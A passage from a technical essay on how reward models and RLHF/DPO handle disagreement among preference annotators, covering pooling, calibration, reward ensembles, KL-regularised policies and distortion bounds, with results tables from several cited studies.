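I think the reply gives a persuasive reason to limit how much the intensity of preferences counts, but it does not justify the particular limit that pooling imposes.

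That limit comes from the shape of the logistic curve and from which pairs are in the dataset. The loss also weights every label equally, so an annotator who labels ten times as many pairs has ten times the weight. And the labels can't be used to tell a low-income student who needs the grant from a zealot, since both choose the same response every time.

The cap also does not remove the incentive to vote strategically. Under the Borda count, voters can gain by misreporting their rankings, for example by placing their favourite's strongest rival last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

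### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on a language-model reward model, with differing instructions standing in for differing opinions. Annotators for Anthropic's HH dataset judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on both sets isn't given the instruction behind each choice, just as a pooled model isn't given the identity of the person who made it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but isn't given to the model.

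In the original data, the prompts revealed which instruction applied, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs according to the opposite instruction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on the resulting data and tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

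| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. People who cared only about harmlessness would find this a poor compromise, even though about half the labels were based on their standard.

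The researchers also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version estimates a mean and a spread. From these they calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the pooled labels. Fang and colleagues later proved that comparisons can't fix the scale of the means and spreads, but rescaling both leaves this share unchanged. The measure can't separate lasting disagreement from ordinary choice noise, so a low value alone doesn't show that annotators hold different views.

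Another version divides the scores into ten categories. When the researchers ranked responses by the first percentile of the resulting distribution, a pessimistic score, the model preferred the harmful response in 13.4% of pairs and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. Ranking this way favours responses that are acceptable under both instructions. If applied to differences of opinion, the same rule would penalise any contested response, including a religious reply that many people would value.

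The experiment shows that a reward model can learn two conflicting standards without its scores showing any sign of the conflict. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens with human annotators, because the researchers deliberately made the conflict hard to detect and a language model supplied half the labels. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time.

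### Learning from majorities

If developers assume that disagreement is symmetric, they can recover the order of the population averages without knowing who made each choice. As the section on averaging showed, the majority on each pair then prefers the response with the higher average. Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which searches for the reward function whose rankings match as many labels as possible. The size of a reward difference doesn't affect this count, so misordering one pair to match another pair's vote share more closely wouldn't increase it.

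In the example with three replies, most annotators prefer A to C, and most prefer each of these to O. If annotators compare all three pairs, the sign estimator therefore ranks the replies A, C, O, regardless of how often each pair appears. If they only compare A and C with O, the labels provide no basis for ranking A against C.

The method recovers the order of the averages but not the strength of preference, because doubling every reward, or stretching the gaps between rewards unevenly, doesn't change how many labels are ranked correctly. However, if rewards are weighted sums of features and the dataset contains sufficiently varied pairs, the order determines the relative sizes of the average weights, and only the overall scale remains unknown.

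Symmetry is a strong assumption, and it fails in the cases that matter most for minorities. When 70% of annotators prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4, A gets most of the votes, so the sign estimator ranks A first, as the standard method does. The sign estimator corrects errors caused by fitting one reward function to many votes, but it can't detect that a minority feels more strongly.

The count of correct labels is also hard to optimise, because it jumps whenever two rewards switch order. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that gradually steepens during training. They prove that for rewards built from features, the error of the exact method falls roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

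They tested the method on 200 simulated personas, chosen from a collection of more than 2,500 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played each persona and gave the probability that the persona would prefer one response to the other in each of 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each persona, the researchers fitted weights on 2,880 language-model features to these probabilities. They treated the average of the weights across personas as the truth, then generated single choices and trained both methods on them.

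| | Standard loss | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between learned and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | About 13% | About 8% |

The angle overstates how badly both methods perform in practice. An error of 63° would reverse the order of 35% of pairs if responses differed equally in all directions. The actual share is much lower, so much of the error must be in combinations of features on which these responses seldom differ.

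It is also unclear how much of the error comes from disagreement between personas. Increasing the variance of the personas' weights twelvefold raised the standard method's angle only from 63° to 74°, while its share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 11.6% to 18.2%. Some of the original 63° may therefore reflect the difficulty of estimating 2,880 weights from limited data. But the sign estimator's advantage grew with disagreement, as the theory predicts, even though the personas' tastes did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

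Aouad and colleagues also compared the sign estimator with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which uses annotator identity. EM alternates between assigning annotators to groups and fitting a separate reward model to each group. It did better than the standard loss with two groups, but its results got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat it in every case. The researchers suggest that the groups were too small or that the algorithm converged on poor solutions. Each simulated annotator had labelled only five pairs, which is little evidence about individual tastes. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment typically labelled many more, so the comparison may be less favourable to the sign estimator on real data.

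The personas themselves are the main reason for caution. Earlier work found that language models could predict the real people's answers to other survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but this does not establish that they can predict which chatbot reply someone would prefer. One model simulated all 200 personas, and its own preferences may have made them too similar. On a typical pair of responses, two personas' probabilities of choosing a given response differed by only 10 percentage points, compared with 68 between the two camps in the grieving-user example.

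## Reward models trained on human labels: margins and calibration

Human labels are a better test of pooling than simulated personas, provided that several people judge the same pair. If disagreement shrinks reward differences, as the mathematics of averaging predicts, a pooled model should have smaller margins on pairs that divide people than on pairs they agree about. The margin is the size of the reward difference, whichever response it favours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, compared these margins on two datasets and found little or no difference. (This is a different team from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who ran the five-country survey.)

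### How often annotators disagree, and why

For MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They chose the better response or declared a tie, and marked their preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each response in 12,000 pairs a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted the scores into preferences, treating a one-point gap as slight and a larger one as significant. They also restored the pairs with the most disagreement, which the usual release of HelpSteer2 omits.

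A pair of responses is diverging if its annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then sorted 50 more pairs from each to check that they agreed. A pair can have several causes, and these were the most common:

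| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators disagreed over two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Their disagreement is understandable, since one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than mistakes.

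The sorting shows that annotators had reasonable grounds to differ, but not that each would make the same choice again. If every annotator had the same 80% chance of choosing A, four annotators would fail to agree unanimously on 59% of pairs, even with no difference in taste. Some diverging pairs are therefore not contested pairs in the sense used here, and finding out how many would require the same people to label the pairs again.

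### Margins on diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One learned from the majority's choice on each pair, and the other from every annotator's label as a separate example. On 500 held-out pairs per dataset, the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. In the table, "agreed" means that no annotator preferred the response the majority rejected.

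| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Tied, according to most annotators | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less decisive on diverging pairs, as the theory would suggest. Another model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores directly, showed a clearer difference, with an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones. But its gap was 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions, which should be the most contested.

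A small margin was also no use for detecting disagreement. If we pick at random one pair with significantly diverging preferences and one with high agreement, the diverging pair has the smaller margin 44% to 49% of the time, depending on the dataset and labels, which is slightly worse than chance.

These results count against the simple expectation that a pooled model becomes cautious wherever people disagree. They don't contradict the mathematics, which compares the pooled log-odds with the population-average difference. Zhang and colleagues had no estimate of that average, so the margins on diverging pairs could be as large as those on agreed pairs and still be too small. The low figures for ties suggest that the margin partly reflects how different two responses are. For example, long and short answers about necklaces differ a lot, and some people can prefer the long answer while others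 prefer the short one.

Because the measure always refers to the response with the higher score, it can't fall below 50%, and random errors in the rewards push it up. If a model's reward differences were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the measure would average 67%, the same as for the all-label MultiPref model on agreed pairs.

Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. The researchers then picked the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred compliance. Developers who rely on this kind of benchmark could therefore miss the same problem in their reward model.

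### Majority, individual and soft labels

A developer with five votes on a pair can keep only the winner (a hard label), train on all five votes separately, or train on the vote share, such as 0.6 (a soft label). *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes hard labels as the more common choice and notes that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement.

Individual votes and soft labels train a reward model toward the same predicted probability. If three of five annotators choose A, the five separate losses add up to five times the loss for a soft label of 0.6, and both are lowest at a predicted probability of 60%. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that, for any number of options, training on one randomly drawn vote per example has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares.

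Training on majority votes instead of individual labels changes the preference strength a reward model learns. In the grieving-user example, a randomly drawn annotator chooses the religious reply 61% of the time. The majority of a five-person panel chooses it 70% of the time, because some of the chance variation between voters cancels out. A flexible model trained on these majority labels would learn log-odds of 0.85, which is much closer to the average difference of 1 than the pooled log-odds of 0.45.

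| Size of panel | Religious reply wins | Log-odds learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 7 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 76% | 1.13 |
| 101 | 99% | 4.5 |

A panel of seven gives the right answer here only by coincidence. The log-odds grow without limit as the number of voters increases, because a large panel almost always picks the more popular reply, even when its lead is slight.

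Majority voting also inflates the margin when annotators agree. If every annotator had a difference of 1, panels of five would choose A 88% of the time, and the model would learn a margin of 1.95. Voting therefore nearly doubles both margins, and the contested pair's margin is still less than half the agreed pair's. Majority labels can offset the overall shrinkage, but they don't remove the relative difference between the two kinds of pair.

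The MultiPref results fit the first half of this account. On agreed pairs, the average probabilities were 79% for the majority-label model and 67% for the all-label model. These correspond to log-odds of 1.32 and 0.71, so the majority-label model's margins were about 1.9 times as large. On HelpSteer2 the ratio was only about 1.2, less than this arithmetic would suggest. But diverging and agreed pairs had similar margins even in the all-label model, so majority voting can't be the main reason for that similarity.

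Training on majority labels also made the MultiPref model overconfident about individual annotators' preferences. Across all test pairs, it gave its preferred response an average probability of 76%, but only 66% of annotators' labels favored that response. For the model trained on all labels, both figures were 65%.

Annotators can also give graded labels. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) allows values such as 0.5 for "same as" and assumes that the average label equals the population's probability of preferring a response. Under this assumption, a finer scale doesn't change the target. The model still learns the pooled log-odds rather than the population-average difference, even though the labels look like measurements of preference strength.

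### Two explanations for the large margins

Overfitting is a known cause of overly large margins. When a pair has one label, the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. A model that can memorise its training pairs will therefore keep widening the margins, even if other people would have chosen differently. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities drifting toward 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models.

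Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on pictures that many people had labelled, drawing one label at random for each picture. Test loss was 0.50 when they drew a new label on every pass through the data and 0.67 when they kept the same label for 50 passes, although the labels came from the same distribution. Most preference datasets have one fixed label per pair, but developers usually make far fewer passes over them.

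Overfitting may explain the findings of Zhang and colleagues, but this is only conjecture, and it is a weak explanation for the all-label models. Conflicting labels on the same pair keep the best-fitting reward difference finite. The researchers also kept the version of each model that performed best during training, and the all-label MultiPref model was not overconfident on average.

A more plausible conjecture is that reward models learn what people like from pairs that annotators agree on, then apply it to similar-looking pairs that they disagree on. Suppose longer responses win 75% of votes in one half of the pairs and 55% in the other, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. It will predict 65% for both, or log-odds of 0.62. The correct pooled log-odds are 1.10 for the first group and 0.20 for the second, so the prediction is a little over half the correct value for the first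 and about three times the correct value for the second. Pooling across pairs has therefore inflated the margins on contested pairs, even though pooling across annotators had shrunk the log-odds the model was trained to match.

This would explain why the all-label model was equally confident about agreed and diverging pairs, even though its accuracy roughly matched its confidence. But Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Their models that also learn a reward variance identified diverging pairs somewhat better than chance, so the text must contain some clues that the standard models don't use.

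### Calibrated to whom?

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers usually group predictions of similar size, compare each group's average prediction with how often the events happened, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

A model can have a low expected calibration error and still mispredict the vote share on every pair. In the example with longer responses, predicting 65% for every pair gives an error of zero, because longer responses win 65% of votes overall, but each prediction is 10 percentage points away from its pair's actual vote share. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) therefore recommends comparing a classifier's prediction for each item with the distribution of human judgements on it. This requires several judgements per item, which most preference datasets lack.

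Calibration can also be measured against correct answers. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) considers multiple-choice questions with correct answers and calls vote shares calibrated if options with 60% of the votes are correct 60% of the time. This makes sense for a factual question, such as who the president of South Africa is, but 61% of votes for the religious reply to the grieving user doesn't mean that reply has a 61% chance of being correct.

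Even when only preferences matter, the right prediction depends on whose choice we want to predict:

| Whose choice | Probability of the religious reply | Matching reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn annotator | 61% | 0.45 |
| The majority in a panel of five | 70% | 0.85 |
| Someone in the half that favours it | 95% | 3 |
| Someone in the other half | 27% | −1 |
| Someone with the average difference | 73% | 1 |

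A pooled model that predicts 61% is perfectly calibrated to the vote share, which Dong and colleagues call the pooled win probability. It has no calibration error left to remove, so further calibration to votes would not bring it closer to any individual annotator or to the population average.

A model can be trained to match the vote share, though, even with one vote per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language-model judges to state the probability that a random member of a population would prefer response B. In one version, the judge states a probability p and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the sampled annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. If 61% of people prefer B, stating 0.61 gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 1 gives only 0.61. Stating the true share always gives the highest average reward, which makes this reward a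 proper scoring rule. The logistic loss is also a proper scoring rule.

Li and colleagues compared two ways to use 50,000 labels to train a judge built on Gemma-2-9B. They trained one judge by ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and another by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. On new pairs, the mean squared error against the vote shares was 0.097 for the first judge and 0.076 for the second, compared with 0.116 for the original model. The single votes may have worked better because they covered more prompts, but the training method also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels.

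Dividing the original Gemma model's log-odds by one well-chosen number reduced the distance to 0.084. It also gave a slightly lower expected calibration error than the reinforcement method (0.083 versus 0.088). With a Qwen model, the same correction worked much less well than training. Dividing by one number can correct general overconfidence, but it can't help a judge identify which pairs people disagree about. All the votes in these experiments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing random personas, so the results show that the method can learn the vote shares of a simulated population, but not necessarily those of real people.

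### Matching vote shares with several reward functions

A developer can represent a vote share with an ensemble of reward functions instead of the margin of a single one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues give each function in the ensemble a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the fraction of annotators who prefer A. In the grieving user example, functions with 61% of the weight should score the religious reply higher.

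A fairly small ensemble of reward functions can come close to matching the fraction of the population that prefers one response to another. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves this by drawing k annotators at random and giving their reward functions equal weight. If a fraction p of the population prefers response A, the fraction in the sample has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since random samples achieve this on average, at least one ensemble must do as well. With 25 functions, the bound corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the population.

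Developers can't copy annotators' reward functions because they never see them. Halpern and colleagues instead train one reward model on the vote shares and each later model on the errors that remain, adjusting the weights after each addition. They don't need to know who cast each vote. The learned reward functions don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations could have produced the same vote shares.

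Researchers built ensembles of up to eight reward models for four datasets. Average support for the majority's choice ranged from 63% in MultiPref to 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. On new prompts, two to four models were often enough to get a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve under their definition. The models also ranked responses differently, and on MultiPref some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings.

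The comparison is less favourable to ensembles than it sounds, because the definition ignores margins. It treats a single reward function as giving all its weight to the response it scores higher, so when one response gets 61% of the votes, the function's squared error is at least 0.15. A pooled Bradley–Terry model could predict 61% for the same pair and have no error. Halpern and colleagues count only the order because they expect it to have the most influence on a language model trained with the rewards. If they are right, a calibrated margin does little to protect the minority, and an ensemble has a real advantage.

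Their definition also treats every vote as a fixed opinion. In the grieving-user example, exactly half the annotators lean toward each reply, but choice noise turns this into a 61% vote share, which a calibrated ensemble reproduces. It would do the same if everybody slightly favoured the religious reply, and so would represent a secular faction that doesn't exist. The researchers also acknowledge that matching the vote share on every pair doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will correctly predict people's favourites among three or more responses.

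### Correcting each rater's scale

Raj's PEBS method, with its personal offsets and slopes, calibrates a pooled reward model to individual people. How far it moves each offset and slope toward the population average depends on how reliable the estimate is. The share of a rater's departure that it keeps is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this rater's estimate)

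If the two variances are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average. With few ratings, the sampling variance is large and the estimate moves further.

On the 100-point slider, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points when everyone shared one offset and slope, 23.7 when each person had their own, and 23.3 when those personal values were adjusted. The drop from 25.5 to 23.3 is the 8.58% reduction reported earlier. Raj obtained a similar improvement, 9.66%, on a dataset of people's harmfulness ratings.

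Most of the gain on PRISM is unrelated to preference strength. Personal offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and personal slopes alone by 0.74%. Offsets, like leniency, cancel from the reward difference, so only the slopes can change how strongly the model predicts that a person prefers one response. Raj also reports that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, with almost no change for the median pair. He attributes this gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel in that loss too.

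At best, the slopes account for variation in sensitivity, since a positive multiplier can't reverse a preference. For people whose tastes differ from the average, the method may make the model more confident in the wrong response.

PEBS also depends on ratings from identifiable people. It did worse than a single offset and slope for everybody when each person gave about three ratings, and it needed five per person to do better. When Raj tried it on MultiPref, whose annotators compare responses instead of rating them on a slider, it reduced the error by 0.47%, although his formula predicted 18%. He attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that variation is normally distributed, which doesn't suit ordered categories such as "slightly better".

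Even on PRISM, the adjustment made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It moves estimates closest to the average for people who gave few ratings, and Raj warns that if these people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the method will make those groups look more average than they are.

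## How distorted reward differences change the trained policy

Reward differences affect users only through the language model that developers train with them, and this training can magnify an error in the rewards or make it irrelevant. Researchers call the language model a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training should raise the policy's average reward without moving it too far from the reference policy, which is the model before this training.

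### The policy that training aims for

For one prompt, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − λ × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over responses sampled from the trained policy, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The KL penalty λ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

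To find the best policy, shift a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. Per unit of probability, the average reward rises by the reward difference d. The penalty rises by λ times the difference between the two log ratios, where a response's log ratio is log(policy probability / reference probability). At the best policy no shift helps, so the gain equals the cost for every pair:

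d = λ × (log ratio of A − log ratio of B)

The only policy that satisfies this for all pairs is

policy probability = reference probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Real training only approximates this optimum.

The policy's log-odds of giving A rather than B are therefore the reference policy's log-odds plus d/λ. Suppose the reference policy gives the grieving user the religious and the secular reply equally often. With λ at 0.5, the population-average difference of 1 would raise the religious reply's share to 88%, while the pooled log-odds of 0.45 raise it to 71%.

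| KL penalty λ | Religious reply, trained on the average (1) | Religious reply, trained on the pooled log-odds (0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 98.9% |

When λ is 1 and the starting policy gives both replies equal probability, the pooled policy gives the religious reply 61% of the time, matching the annotators' vote. Lowering λ to 0.1 makes it give that reply almost every time, and the attenuation then has little effect.

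When pooling gets the direction of a preference wrong, a low λ magnifies the error in the policy. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators preferred A by 1 and 30% preferred B by 4, so the average difference was −0.5, but the pooled log-odds were +0.07. With λ at 0.5, the pooled policy gives A 53% of the time, whereas a policy based on the average difference would give it 27% of the time. With λ at 0.05, the pooled policy gives A 80% of the time, whereas the other would almost never give it. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in this way.

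### Shrinkage that training can undo

If pooling multiplies every reward difference by the same factor, multiplying λ by that factor restores the intended policy, because only the ratio d/λ enters the formula. In a population with Hougaard's stable frailties, where every difference halves, halving λ fully restores the policy. A developer who chooses λ by measuring how far the policy moves from the reference doesn't need to know the factor. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy for any λ has the highest average reward of all policies no farther from the reference. Multiplying every reward by the same factor doesn't change which policy that is.

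Best-of-n selection is even more robust. The developer leaves the policy unchanged, samples n responses and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model therefore only has to be correct up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order.

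That argument covers best-of-n but not training with a KL penalty. Take three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. If annotators differ only in sensitivity, as in the earlier table, comparisons with the worst response would give the other two rewards of 0.87 and 1.52. The order is unchanged, so best-of-n makes the same choices. But with λ at 0.5 and a starting policy that gives all three responses equal probability, the trained policy's share for the best response falls from 98% to 76%. No single λ corrects this, because restoring the original odds against the worst response takes a λ of 0.44 for the middle response and 0.25 for the best one.

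### Shrinkage that changes the trade-offs

Taste variation can also change the order. In the example with accuracy and religious tone, annotators gave the two features equal weight on average and disagreed only about tone. The pooled model assigned a reward difference of 2 to a 2-point lead in accuracy, but only 0.93 to a 2-point lead in tone. The population-average difference is 2 in both cases, so with λ at 0.5 the policy should produce the better response 98% of the time. It does so for accuracy, but reaches only 87% for tone.

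Lowering λ to 0.23 brings tone up to 98%, but it worsens conflicts between accuracy and tone. When A led by 1.5 on accuracy and B by 2 on tone, the average annotator preferred B by 0.5, while the reward model favoured A by 0.57. The policy should give A 27% of the time, but it does so 76% of the time with λ at 0.5 and 92% with λ at 0.23. Best-of-n would always choose A over B.

The loss in average reward can still be small. Suppose accuracy and tone are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1 across the reference policy's responses. Multiplying such a distribution by exp(weight × feature/λ) moves its mean by weight/λ. With both weights at 1 and λ at 0.5, training would raise both features by 2. The pooled model's weights are 1 and roughly 0.47, so a policy trained on it that moves equally far from the reference raises accuracy by 2.6 and tone by 1.2. The average annotator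 still gets 94% of the possible gain in reward.

If a reward model built on normally distributed features misorders a share m of pairs, the policy achieves a fraction cos(πm) of the best possible gain at the same distance. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the standard loss misordered about 13% of pairs and the sign estimator about 8%. By this rule, they would achieve 92% and 97% of the gain. These are rough figures for simulated people, and an average can hide a large loss to the annotators who care most about tone.

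### Why direct preference optimisation has the same problem

DPO needs no separate reward model. It replaces d in the Bradley–Terry formula with λ × (log ratio of A − log ratio of B), and Z cancels in the subtraction.

DPO removes a stage of training but keeps that stage's assumption. For the grieving user, 61% of labels favour the religious reply, so DPO adjusts the policy until λ times the difference in log ratios is 0.45. With λ at 0.5, this gives the same 71% as before. Shirali and colleagues locate the error in DPO's derivation. A policy that served the population average would match the mean of the annotators' reward differences. But the probability that a label favours a given reply is the mean of the annotators' choice probabilities, and DPO's loss treats it as the logistic function of their mean reward difference. These two values are close only if annotators barely differ on the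 pair.

### How much average welfare the policy can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a ratio called distortion. They give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that a person's log-odds of choosing A are β times the difference in utility. (This β describes how sharply people choose and is unrelated to λ. It is the largest reward difference that anyone can have.) Then

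distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the learned policy

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the policy provides half of what was possible. The bounds assume unlimited data and the population on which the method does worst. For large β they are roughly as follows:

| Method | No KL constraint | Policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β |
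| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy without reducing the votes to one reward per response. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. If people pick their most preferred response over their least preferred one 99% of the time, β is about 4.6. Nash learning then guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, and RLHF without a constraint guarantees at most 5.5.

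Even the best method loses some average utility, because votes understate strong preferences. Suppose about 10% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.05. With β at 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.10 and each of the others averages 0.045.

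The constraint hurts RLHF because it can rule out the response with the highest learned reward and leave a choice between two whose rewards are poorly estimated. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, and the following numbers fit their construction. 96% of people value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve Z. X wins 4.6% of its comparisons with Z and Y wins 4.9%, so Y gets a higher reward than X. X would win 70% of direct comparisons with Y, but the dataset contains hardly any.

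This is harmless without a constraint, because the policy moves to Z. But if the trained policy must stay close to a reference policy that almost never produces Z, only X and Y are available. The trained policy then moves to Y, whose average utility is 0.04, even though X's is 0.21. As β grows, a smaller minority is enough to put Y ahead, so the ratio grows exponentially. If developers correlate the choice of the two responses in each pair, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

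These are worst cases, and this one needs an unusual combination of conditions. Y's learned lead over X is only 0.08, so with λ at 0.5 the policy would still split almost evenly between them. The comparisons must also come from a very different source than the reference policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. In a representative case of RLHF with clipped rewards, they find that distortion grows roughly as β times B, where B bounds the size of the log ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two sources match, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second is better read as a refinement of the first than as a rebuttal.

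It is better to collect comparisons of the reference policy's own responses than to reuse an old public dataset, whose responses came from other sources.

Losses on real preferences can be much smaller than the bounds. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person for training, then measured welfare on held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, though choosing among four coffees is far simpler than choosing among the possible replies to a prompt.

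### Letting sensitivity vary during training

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring the mixed logit into DPO. Ordinary DPO multiplies the difference in log ratios by a fixed λ, which acts as the annotators' sensitivity. MixDPO replaces λ with a random sensitivity s and averages over it:

loss = −log(average over s of the logistic function of s × difference in log ratios)

The sensitivity follows a lognormal or a gamma distribution, and training adjusts the distribution along with the policy. Imai and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on PRISM, HH, and the English part of Community Alignment. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses to 425 test prompts per dataset with the responses of the same model before preference training. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won.

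| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

MixDPO's headline result is a gain of 11.2 percentage points for Pythia on PRISM with the gamma version. A second set of results in the paper's appendix gives 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for MixDPO in the same setting, a gain of about 5 points. In that set, a fixed lognormal distribution reached 63.5%, while the learned one reached 61.0%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the altered shape of the loss rather than from anything learned about annotators. On HH, the gamma version did 11 to 17 points worse than DPO, which is hard to reconcile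 with the claim that MixDPO reduces to ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform.

Imai and colleagues also measured preference margins, the log probability the policy gives the response an annotator chose minus the log probability it gives the rejected one. Under DPO, education groups with few annotators tended to have smaller margins. For Pythia on PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin or left it unchanged for every age, gender, education and employment group, and for all three conversation types.

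A larger margin, or difference in log ratios, doesn't prove that a policy measures preference strength better. Averaging over the sensitivity s flattens the logistic curve, so the policy needs a larger margin to predict the same vote. To match an 88% vote, DPO with λ at 0.1 needs a margin of 20, while MixDPO's initial gamma distribution requires about 25, and both policies then fit the votes equally well. Votes alone can't determine the scale of the margins, because doubling every sensitivity and halving every margin leaves the loss unchanged.

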